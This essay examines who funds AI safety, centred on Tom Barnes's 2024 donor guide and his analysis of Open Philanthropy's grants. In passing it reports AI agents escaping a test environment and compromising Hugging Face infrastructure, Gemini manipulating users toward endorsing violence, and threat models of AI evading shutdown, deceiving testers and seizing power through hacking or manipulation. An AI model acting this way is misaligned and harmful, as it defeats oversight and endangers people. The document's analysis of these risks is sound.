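# Tom Barnes on who funds AI safety and what goes unfunded

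## Who pays for AI safety, and what Barnes wrote about it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from doing serious harm. It includes technical AI safety (research on making the systems safe) and work on the laws, policies and institutions around them. Little of this work earns revenue outside the AI companies, so the people who do it there rely largely on grants, and what they study depends a good deal on who funds them. Tom Barnes examined that dependence in 2024 as a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving and runs its own grantmaking funds.

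Barnes joined Founders Pledge in September 2021, after a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Warwick and an internship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, according to his staff biography, *Tom Barnes*. He has also worked part-time as a manager of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give money and time. In 2024 he went on secondment to the UK government as an expert in AI policy. His main takeaway, according to Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, was that governments are not prepared for the dangers that advanced AI will soon pose. Founders Pledge's 2026 page *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* lists three staff, not including Barnes.

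Barnes set out his views on funding mainly in three works from 2024. In June, Founders Pledge released his guide for donors on risks from advanced AI as a 140-page technical report and a condensed version, along with recommendations to fund four organisations. Barnes announced it under his own name in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), using nearly the same words as the charity's launch page, so the key points listed there are both his and the charity's. When a reader asked what "advanced AI" meant, Barnes replied that he used it much like "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) and was deliberately loose about the definition.

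In September, the Future of Life Institute released a podcast interview, *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (2024). It opens with nine minutes on safety and capabilities spending, then covers competition between companies, government preparedness and resilience. In October, Barnes published a short analysis of the technical safety grants made by Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. He found that about two thirds of the 2024 money went to evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do.

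### Four sources of money

Foundations and very rich individuals give the most. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, was for some years the second-largest funder. As of 2023, the median AI safety grant was $265,000 at Open Philanthropy and $216,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

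Smaller donors can give directly, but many use pooled funds, where specialists choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund is the best known in this field. Its median grant was $23,000, enough to pay for one person's career change or a few months of independent research. Another pooled fund, the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (the GCR Fund), granted $1.67 million to ten organisations in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). That sum covered nuclear, biological and great-power risks as well as AI.

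Governments fund academic research and, increasingly, their own institutes. The US National Science Foundation committed $10 million a year to AI safety research in 2023 and 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds within two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

AI companies are the remaining source of funding. They pay their safety teams from the same revenue and investment that fund new models, rarely through grants, so their contribution does not appear in any grant database.

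Money also passes between these groups, so it is easy to count twice. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2022 income came from Open Philanthropy, as did $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million. More recently, companies and foundations have also become harder to tell apart. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, has begun to fund work on what it calls AI resilience, and its wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

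### What the totals include

Any total for AI safety funding depends on what counts as AI safety. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish two communities that outsiders often confuse. One, usually called AI ethics, works on bias, transparency, accountability and inequality. The other concentrates on severe or catastrophic harm, including systems that escape human control. Both care about privacy, manipulation, job losses and independent auditing, so a grant for auditing AI systems could belong to either. Campos and Schiff concede that their description oversimplifies many of the people involved.

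Stephen McAleese's 2023 estimates illustrate how such choices affect a total. McAleese used a narrow definition, counting only research aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and leaving out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labour market. For the foundations and pooled funds, he added up entries in their public grant databases and subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. For 2022, this gave about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund had promised around $32 million more by August of that year, but it collapsed in November along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and some of those grants may never have been paid.

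Companies publish no such database, so McAleese estimated their spending from headcount. He guessed the size of each safety team (5 to 20 people at DeepMind and at OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, 5 to 15 at the start-up Conjecture) and multiplied it by the cost per employee. He set that cost at roughly twice the median salary, because the tax returns of two safety nonprofits showed that they spent 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills in total. The result was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese thought this was probably too low, because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

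Barnes had the most trouble estimating the contribution from universities. His estimates ranged from $220,000 a year, counting only academics with ties to effective altruism, to $64 million, counting everyone whose work might be relevant. He also cited a rough argument that academia contributes about as much as all the effective altruist funders combined, because it does so much work on neighbouring subjects such as robustness. He settled on $1 million, plus $10 million from the National Science Foundation. With $1 million each for small donors and other individuals, his sources outside the main funds came to about $45 million for 2023. Adding the $85 million that the three surviving funds gave in 2022 brings the total for the field to roughly $130 million a year.

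That total depends heavily on what counts as AI safety funding. In 2022 the UK's public research funder announced £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training in AI. The subjects ranged from healthcare to defence and included "responsible and trustworthy AI". McAleese counted none of this multi-year programme, which would exceed his entire annual total if counted in full.

Philanthropic funding has grown enormously since then. The table compares McAleese's 2022 figures with amounts for 2025 and 2026 from the funders' own grant lists, announcements and job advertisements.

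| Funder | 2022 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 73 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | not counted | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | not counted | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 7 | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | not counted | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | 0 | 20 |
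| Manifund | none | 6 | 6 |

The 2025 column adds up to about $540 million and the 2026 column to about $1.8 billion, though the 2026 total is much less certain. Longview, which advises large donors, reported that the money it had moved rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, and the forecast doubles that half-year's increase. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants, and the $250 million is a guess at how much of its $1 billion budget for all causes will go to AI safety. Some money is again counted twice, where one funder gives through another.

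The scope has widened too. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds work on the welfare of AI systems. McAleese would have left some of this out. Part of the rise since 2022 therefore comes from a looser definition, but that is unlikely to explain most of it, because the largest funder alone went from $73 million to $400 million. The columns also exclude government budgets and company safety teams, so the $1.8 billion is not comparable with McAleese's $130 million. The like-for-like starting point is closer to $85 million.

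### Safety spending against capabilities spending

Barnes's conversation with the Future of Life Institute begins by comparing global spending on AI safety with spending on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. People who work on AI risk often make this comparison, and they nearly always find a large gap. The size of the gap depends on what they count as safety spending and what they count as capabilities spending.

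Capabilities spending could include only research and the training of new models, or also data centres and chips, many of which serve existing customers. On the safety side, the main choice is whether to count the companies' own teams. McAleese's figures for 2023 total about $98 million without them and $130 million with them. Including them would therefore cut any ratio of capabilities to safety spending by about a quarter, or by between 16% and 36% across his range for company spending. A hypothetical ratio of 100 to 1 would become 75 to 1, which would still leave capabilities spending far higher than safety spending.

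A harder problem is that some work belongs in both halves. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and counts it as a contribution to safety. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so a company could honestly list a large part of its training budget under either heading.

Even if everyone agreed on the ratio, it would not tell a donor how much safety spending is enough. If a company doubles its data centres to serve more users of a model it already has, the ratio gets twice as bad, while the amount of safety research worth doing may hardly change. Capabilities money also goes heavily into hardware, and safety money mostly into salaries, so the gap is wider in dollars than in people. The field may also be unable to absorb a sudden large increase in funding. The careers charity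 80,000 Hours has argued that AI safety lacks skilled people more than it lacks funds, since a good researcher takes years to train and a donor can write a cheque in a day. The usual reply is that skilled people are scarce partly because there are too few paid training places.

A donor needs an estimate of the risk and of how much each extra dollar would reduce it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work this out for the United States. According to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), his result is that the country should spend between 1% and 8% of its GDP each year on reducing the danger, which is about $290 billion at the low end. (An "OOM" is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) Jones starts from the value that US policymakers place on preventing one death, around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of dying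 is worth $100,000 to each person. How much a country should spend then depends on how large the risk is and how well the spending works, not on how much is spent on capabilities.

Even the low figure is about 160 times what philanthropists are expected to give in 2026. It is also very sensitive to its assumptions. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a later extension of the model, gives Jones's range as 1% to 15% of a purely selfish person's income. It also finds that a modest concern for others, no stronger than existing foreign aid budgets imply, roughly doubles the optimal amount.

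A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times cheaper than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. The objection has little bearing on Jones's question of what a rich country should pay to protect its citizens, because rich countries already pay such prices for road safety and medicine. It matters much more to a philanthropist who could give to either cause and wants to know which gift does more good. The philanthropist can't work that out from the fact that a government ought to spend billions on AI safety.

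### Founders Pledge's own interests

Founders Pledge gains when donors believe that the largest funders leave important work unfunded. On its 2026 programme page, it presents its GCR Fund as a way to fill gaps where those funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular actors. Founders Pledge asked readers to donate to the fund on its 2024 launch page, as did Barnes in his own announcement. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), published on a page with an invitation to donate, reports that the fund directed over $1 million in six months to projects on the risks of frontier AI.

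Founders Pledge has also taken money from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* lists three recommended grants totalling $5.2 million, a further $1.5 million from 2020 and an earlier grant of $1.03 million. All of these predate Barnes's arrival. Any influence they had on him would presumably have made him gentler towards Open Philanthropy, but his October 2024 analysis was critical of its choices. The two organisations still work together on biosecurity.

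These interests could bias Barnes's judgments about which kinds of work are missing and whether a new donor should pay for them. They are less likely to bias his sums, because anyone can recount the grants in a public database. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also argues that AI safety needs more philanthropic funders, but its agreement is weak support because it too is looking for other donors to work with.

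## The 2024 guide for donors: why a gap exists and where to give

Barnes argues that highly capable general AI systems will probably arrive within a couple of decades, perhaps within a few years, and could cause catastrophes. In his view, the companies building them are racing without enough caution, and governments lack the resources and expertise to restrain those companies and may come under their influence. He therefore concludes in his announcement that philanthropists "can and must step in". This conclusion depends mostly on his claims about companies and governments, because a donor might do more good elsewhere if either were already doing enough.

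### Why companies might spend too little on safety

In the condensed version of the guide, Barnes gave an economic reason to expect too little caution from AI companies. They stand to make enormous profits from powerful systems, while society bears the costs. Economists call such costs negative externalities, and Barnes compared them to those of a chemical company that pollutes a river or a large bank whose failure endangers others. Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends more on safety may fall behind one that spends less. Barnes expected companies to take some precautions, but fewer than society needs.

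Matthew Barnett, a reader who commented under the announcement, thought the argument was wrong. All technologies have externalities, he wrote, and if AI threatens everyone's life, it threatens the developers' lives too, so it is unclear whether fully rational and informed developers would have any incentive to race. Barnett blamed ignorance instead. Nobody can easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over decades, so developers may act unwisely without meaning to harm others. If the problem is externalities, a government might tax AI development or regulate it to similar effect, but if the problem is ignorance, it would do better to investigate how AI is likely to develop.

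Barnett is right that developers have something to lose, but they bear only a tiny part of the loss. At Charles Jones's figure of $10 million per life, a precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand is worth $1,000 to each person. That comes to $5 million for a company with 5,000 employees and $340 billion for the 340 million people of the United States. If the precaution costs $1 billion in delayed revenue, a company that counts only the lives of its employees, or even those of their families too, will refuse it, although the country would gain 340 times the cost.

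Competition weakens the incentive further. If one company stops while its rivals continue, it gives up revenue but most of the danger remains. A developer who thinks its rivals are more reckless may even conclude that staying ahead is the responsible choice. Better information does not remove this problem. In July 2026, according to Notebookcheck, more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build tools for a verifiable brake on AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories know about the danger, but they want the government to help make slowing down possible. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune in 2025 that AI chiefs feel "irresistible pressure" to avoid being overtaken. The letter is better evidence because it came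 from inside the companies, whereas Tegmark campaigns against the race.

Barnett's argument is stronger on speed. Much of the benefit of AI also goes to people other than its developers, so the public loses something when a precaution delays a useful system. Externalities give companies a reason to underspend on precautions, but they don't determine how much delay is worth accepting. Ignorance can be part of the problem and Barnes's explanation can still hold, because companies will also tend to underfund knowledge about where AI is heading, which helps everyone, including their competitors. A donor who accepts Barnett's diagnosis should probably still give, but more to forecasting and measurement and less to campaigns for regulation.

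Barnett also disputed two passages in the technical report. Barnes had written that developers must get a powerful system's goals right on the first try, because a system with the wrong goals would try to disable humans before they could shut it down. Barnett replied that the first general systems would be too weak to do this, so people would have many chances to learn. Barnes had also listed ways a system might seize power, including hacking, manipulation and siphoning money from financial markets. Barnett thought trade, compromise and the courts would usually serve an AI's purposes better.

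Events in 2026 gave both Barnett and Barnes some support. Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law. In one case, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. People could learn from these failures, as Barnett expected, but the Hugging Face breach was also an example of hacking, which was on Barnes's list.

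### Whether governments already fill the gap

Barnes called governments under-resourced, ill-equipped and vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Britain is a hard test of this claim because it has one of the strongest government teams in the field. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, put the AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. That is about $80 million a year for a single institute, close to the $85 million that the three main philanthropic funds gave the whole field in 2022. The institute also funds outside research, and it puts its grants at over £15 million.

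The institute is rich by the standards of AI safety, but it is a modest part of government spending on AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the institute's four-year allocation of £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute spends the extra £120 million over the same four years, its budget will rise by half.

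The institute has funding but no legal powers, so companies take part voluntarily when it tests models before release. Companies will also supply much of what the biosecurity laboratory needs. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts the contribution from OpenAI and Anthropic at up to £200 million in resources, compared with £100 million from the government. Officials therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they examine, though this does not prove that the companies have captured the institute. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

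Government bodies can also lose political support quickly. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), which argues for an independent, permanently endowed body, notes that the United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. Sammy Martin, a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, warned in mid-2026 that support for the British institute had weakened too, but that now looks too gloomy. In September, Andy Burnham's government made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The extra £120 million followed a month later.

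The European Union has the reverse of Britain's problem. Its AI Office gained binding powers over frontier AI in August 2026, but Martin wrote shortly beforehand that it lacked the capacity to enforce the rules on manipulation. So Barnes's description of governments as "under-resourced" still holds in part, but it no longer fits all of them equally well.

### Four areas and four organisations

Barnes recommended one organisation for each of four areas (resilience, government capacity, coordination between major players, and technical research), though the organisations don't match the areas neatly.

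For resilience, Barnes chose the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks from AI and biology and on how governments manage risk. In an assessment reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, Founders Pledge credits the centre with influencing the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. Most of this work is advice to senior officials, so Barnes could equally well have chosen it for government capacity.

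In *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, Founders Pledge recommends LawAI for that area mainly because lawmakers need legal expertise to write AI rules that are precise and can survive a court challenge. Founders Pledge expected more money to pay for operations staff, research, policy advice and the training of lawyers. According to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), its staff have since briefed Congressional staff on a proposed federal AI moratorium and advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose models. LawAI is the closest fit of the four because it supplies skills that governments lack.

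The Effective Institutions Project, the guide's choice for coordination, tries to influence AI companies, governments and international bodies. It also brings together rival camps within the AI debate. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* shows that much of its activity concerns donors. The project held a workshop for funders who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, and a six-session course for other funders. That may be useful, but it is quite different from coordinating "major global players", as Barnes's announcement put it.

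FAR.AI, the choice for technical research, has arguably done more of that. It has brought Western and Chinese scientists together for talks on AI safety, and it also studies how to make AI systems robust and how to evaluate them. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* presents safety as a public good that attracts much less investment than profitable capabilities. FAR.AI has since attracted more funding. It secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were among the main contributors. A small donor's unrestricted gift to FAR.AI probably matters less now than it did in 2024.

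### Resilience

Barnes lists resilience first, and his advice on it differs most from what donors usually hear. In the condensed guide, he suggested contingency plans, similar to pandemic preparedness or nuclear wargaming, and infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI systems. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, a later article not credited to Barnes, develops the idea.

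The article begins with fire safety. A sensible owner tries to prevent fires but also installs alarms and extinguishers and plans an evacuation, in case prevention fails. Founders Pledge applies the same approach to AI in three layers:

- Prevention lowers the chance that anyone deploys a dangerous AI system.
- Response lowers the chance that a deployed system gains widespread power.
- Resilience lowers the chance that such a system destroys humanity's long-term potential.

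The overall risk is the product of three probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone deploys a dangerous system, a 20% chance that it then gains widespread power and a 50% chance that this ends in existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 2%, and halving any one of these figures brings it to 1%. A donor should look for the figure that is cheapest to halve, which may well be the second or third if most money already goes to preventing deployment. But those two figures have to describe the systems that get past prevention. A system that has fooled its developers in testing is likely to be unusually capable, and so unusually hard to stop.

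Founders Pledge also uses "resilience" more broadly, for anything that helps between deployment and an existential threat. It says these measures are meant to raise the takeover threshold, the point at which an AI system has enough capabilities to disempower humanity. Raising the threshold would give people more time before AI reached it. If AI capabilities doubled every year, doubling the threshold would add one year, or four months if capabilities doubled every four months. The threshold could also fall if armies or power grids came to depend on AI.

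Some of the proposed measures are ordinary emergency planning: protocols for containing a dangerous system, better preparation for disasters in general, and protection against pandemics and nuclear war, which a hostile AI might exploit. Others are shutdown mechanisms, training key people to resist bribery and blackmail, and keeping AI out of nuclear command and critical infrastructure. The strangest is to guarantee even a misaligned AI some resources, so that it has a reason to cooperate. This works only if an AI with the wrong goals would accept a bargain, and Barnett's point about trade and compromise supports that assumption.

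Founders Pledge gives four reasons to fund resilience. Resilience provides a backup when prevention fails. It helps against several AI threats at once, and against other catastrophes too. Philanthropists give it less attention than technical research or governance. It is also likely to be easier than prevention, because competition makes dangerous deployments harder to stop and crisis managers already know much of what resilience requires.

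The last reason is the weakest. Founders Pledge compares *full* prevention, which may be impossible, with partial resilience, but a donor needs to compare the next million dollars spent on each. Some resilience work looks easier on that basis, since a government can write an emergency plan without any company's consent. But a shutdown mechanism needs the cooperation of whoever runs the computers, and keeping AI out of critical systems means resisting the same competitive pressure that makes prevention difficult. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the opposite trend, with growing military use of commercial AI systems. Familiar crisis management should work best against accidents, misuse and fairly weak rogue agents, but resilience may be no easier than prevention against a system that can outwit the crisis managers.

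The claim of neglect is also dated. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced resilience as the OpenAI Foundation's next major programme, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international list of research priorities, gives societal resilience its own chapter. But the foundation's stake in OpenAI makes it an awkward sponsor for plans to shut down the company's systems, so that work may still need independent donors.

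Founders Pledge's own contribution was a $156,770 grant to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The grant paid for research on how the US government could see more of what frontier developers are doing, recognise early warning incidents and work with companies to contain them, and for recommendations to policymakers. This research belongs to the response layer of the three-layer scheme, and it looks like a good choice of subject after the containment failures of 2026.

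### What the GCR Fund paid for in 2026

Martin described five grants from the first half of 2026, totaling $1,164,600. About $965,000 came from the GCR Fund and the remaining $200,000 from the Founders Pledge community.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Area served |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of manipulation by AI, for the EU AI Office | Government capacity, technical research |
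| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on the same problem | Government capacity, technical research |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard that makes test results comparable | Government capacity, technical research |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions | Government capacity |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 policy organisations | Coordination, but among nonprofits |

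Four of the five grants support government capacity, and none is mainly for resilience, although Future Matters should help organisations react faster to a major model release. Even the think tank Barnes had chosen to represent resilience received money for polling and press work. About two thirds of the total went to evaluations, about the same share Barnes had criticised at Open Philanthropy in 2024. The comparison is rough because his figure covered only technical safety grants, but it suggests the fund had moved somewhat away from his priorities.

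Martin made this choice because the EU AI Office was about to gain enforcement powers over risks it could not yet measure, and Google was the only major AI company whose published safety framework tracked manipulation. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when a user asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The best argument for funding such evaluations is that this one led to a fix. The two grants for manipulation tests total $700,000, which the EU could easily afford, so the donors' advantage was probably speed.

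A year earlier, Rethink Priorities had commissioned Michael Dickens to review neglected work, though he stressed that the views were his own. Dickens concluded that the field has plenty of people studying policy and too few trying to get it adopted. His quick estimate was that advocacy, communication and other work on implementation receive less than 10% of what research does. He also cited a count of LinkedIn profiles that found three governance researchers for every advocate. His top suggestions on AI risk were to talk to policymakers and to write legislation. He argued that research takes years to produce results and that transformative AI may arrive sooner.

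These figures are less reliable than they appear. Dickens spent three months on the review, had no background in policy and made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to each kind of work. Rethink Priorities had asked for a survey of the whole field, but he limited it from the start to advocacy and animal welfare, partly because he already thought advocacy was neglected. The review is better evidence that an informed observer saw a gap than of the gap's size.

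Dickens and Barnes agree that governments will not act well without outside help, and LawAI's advice on drafting is close to what Dickens wanted. Barnes recommended technical research, but Dickens set it aside because he considered it better funded and already well supplied with grantmakers. The GCR Fund's 2026 grants fall between the two positions, because only the $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, about 9% of the total, is plainly for public communication. Advocacy can backfire, and Dickens admitted that some people he respects expect it to by default. His main evidence against this view is that peaceful protests tend to increase public support. He infers from this, without direct evidence, that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to do harm.

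## What Barnes found in Open Philanthropy's grant database

Barnes spent a few hours researching his *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024). He downloaded Open Philanthropy's public list of grants, kept those filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and split them into policy and non-policy. He then assigned each non-policy grant a research area, such as evaluations or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and grouped the areas into five clusters: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluating, field-building (attracting and training new people) and other. He usually categorized grants by name alone, and he warned that he had miscategorized some.

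Sorting grants by name is crude, but it probably didn't distort his main result much. Most of the evaluation money came from one open call for benchmarks, and those grants are easy to recognise. For example, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) lists $2,937,000 for a test of how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks. That grant was about a tenth of all the technical safety money Barnes found for 2024.

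Barnes counted $28 million in grants, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining 32% went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and everything else. He concluded that very few of the grants were directly aimed at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safely built.

### How far other funding fell

Excluding evaluations, Barnes found that Open Philanthropy gave $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. He projected $10.8 million for 2024, which would be a fall of 82.6% in two years.

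His summary rounds the fall to about 80%, so a reader who works backwards from it can get the wrong figure for 2022. If evaluations took 68% of $28 million, about $9 million was left, and an 80% fall to $9 million implies a 2022 figure of $45 million. Barnes's data show $62.1 million. The difference comes partly from the rounding and partly from his projection of ten months of grants to a full year, which turns $9 million into $10.8 million.

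A member of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking staff replied under the post, agreeing with most of it. The reply pointed out that the year had two months left and that the website did not yet show every approved grant, so the 2024 figure was not directly comparable with earlier ones. Barnes's projection allowed for the missing months but not for the delay in publishing grants. Suppose the delay had hidden $10 million of work other than evaluations. The 2024 figure would then be $20.8 million, and the fall would be 66%. (Starting from the mistaken $45 million, with no projection, would give 58%.)

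Open Philanthropy's later figures suggest that $10 million was a good guess. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), put the 2024 total for technical safety research at roughly $50 million, including about $25 million for benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gave the total as $46 million. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, by Jake Mendel (2025), a grantmaker on the technical safety team, gave $40 million. The table subtracts the $25 million for benchmarks from each total and compares the remainder with Barnes's figure for 2022.

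| Basis for the 2024 figure | Non-evaluation grants ($ million) | Fall since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes's projection | 10.8 | 83% |
| The projection plus a hypothetical $10 million | 20.8 | 66% |
| Mendel's total, less benchmarks | 15 | 76% |
| The 2026 letter's total, less benchmarks | 21 | 66% |
| Berger's 2025 total, less benchmarks | 25 | 60% |

The funder may not define technical safety exactly as Barnes did, and it may have funded evaluations other than the benchmarks. Still, funding for other work fell by more than half on all of these figures. Barnes was somewhat closer on the share that went to evaluations. He put it at 68%, and benchmarks made up between 50% and 63% of the later totals.

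### Direct work and investment

Barnes also found that most of the money went to investment rather than direct work. He defined direct work as research that aims to improve safety today, including interpretability, robustness, value alignment, theory and control (methods for keeping an AI system in check even if it has the wrong goals). He defined investment as grants whose benefits come through later effects, such as training people or reducing uncertainty, and he included evaluations in it.

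Barnes's decision to class evaluations as investment determines the result for 2024. Evaluations received 68% of the money, so investment's share was at least 68% before he counted any grants for forecasting or training. If he had classed evaluations as direct work, investment's share would have been at most 32%. The investment finding therefore adds no independent evidence to the first finding.

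The placement of theory and evaluations is also debatable, because Barnes's two classes describe what a grant is about better than when it will have results. Theory counts as direct work, although a theoretical result may take years to make any system safer. Evaluations count as investment, although FAR.AI's tests of manipulation led Google to change Gemini.

A commenter, Brian Tan, noticed a larger omission. Barnes's filter left out Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a separate programme through which Open Philanthropy paid for much of its technical field-building. Through that programme, for instance, Open Philanthropy recommended £563,600 for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that supports people working on AI safety in the city.

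The omitted sums were large. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building together in 2024. Subtracting the $46 million for technical safety leaves roughly $122 million. If most of that went to training and career support, Barnes greatly understated how far the funder favoured investment. But the same money makes the fall since 2022 look less like a retreat from technical safety, because Open Philanthropy was paying to train the researchers. Some of them also do research while they train. Berger's review credits graduates of mentorship programmes the funder supports with contributions to interpretability and to preventing loss of control.

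### Whether evaluations lead to action

The rules of the benchmark call support Barnes's description of what the grants funded. Open Philanthropy opened the call in late 2023 because experts disagreed sharply about what AI agents would soon be able to do, and existing tests could not settle the disagreement. Most of those tests consisted of self-contained questions for a chatbot, while others put agents in games or gave them simple errands on the web. Open Philanthropy asked instead for tasks from real professions, with the hardest tasks taking a human expert several hours. The grants were meant to measure how capable AI agents were rather than how safely they behaved, and the call excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests and tests of a model's values or alignment.

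Open Philanthropy hoped that high benchmark scores would make sceptics take the risks more seriously and that low scores would reassure people who expected a catastrophe soon. Policymakers could then base safety rules on something closer to a scientific consensus. Open Philanthropy also considered whether better benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. The risk was real, because a benchmark gives developers a target. One grant of about $1 million went to a Princeton team whose leader also builds AI agents.

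Barnes worried that people would learn a great deal from evaluations about how and when frightening systems emerge, but that this wouldn't prevent anyone from building them. He also doubted that anyone would act on the results once such systems existed. He linked to an essay about whether even catching an AI trying to escape would convince its developer to slow down or withdraw it.

In its reply, Open Philanthropy disputed the second point, arguing that evaluation results show what a model can do and how quickly models are improving, and that in many possible futures this would make people more willing to adopt safeguards, including expensive ones. It did not claim that evaluations reduce danger by themselves. Berger and Oehlsen later wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, much as Barnes had, that evaluations can help to identify risks but reducing them takes safeguards.

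So the dispute is mainly about whether anyone acts on a bad result. Agreeing on a response beforehand can make action more likely. Under an "if-then commitment", a company promises to take a particular step, such as pausing training, if a model shows a particular ability. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which announced a second call for evaluations in early 2025, named these commitments as a main reason to pay for better tests.

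A commenter called Søren rejected that reasoning, calling the companies' safety frameworks a form of "safety-washing" and arguing that nobody could base a useful decision on tests such as Cybench, the Stanford cybersecurity benchmark. The funder's representative answered that companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not govern these decisions in the long run. The representative added that the tests would not determine exactly what to do, but that they were already used in company policies and proposals for regulation. They would need to become harder, the representative said, before people could rely on them.

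By 2025, developers were using the tests. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that pre-release checks on frontier models include Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. That alone doesn't answer Barnes, because a company can run a test and ignore the score.

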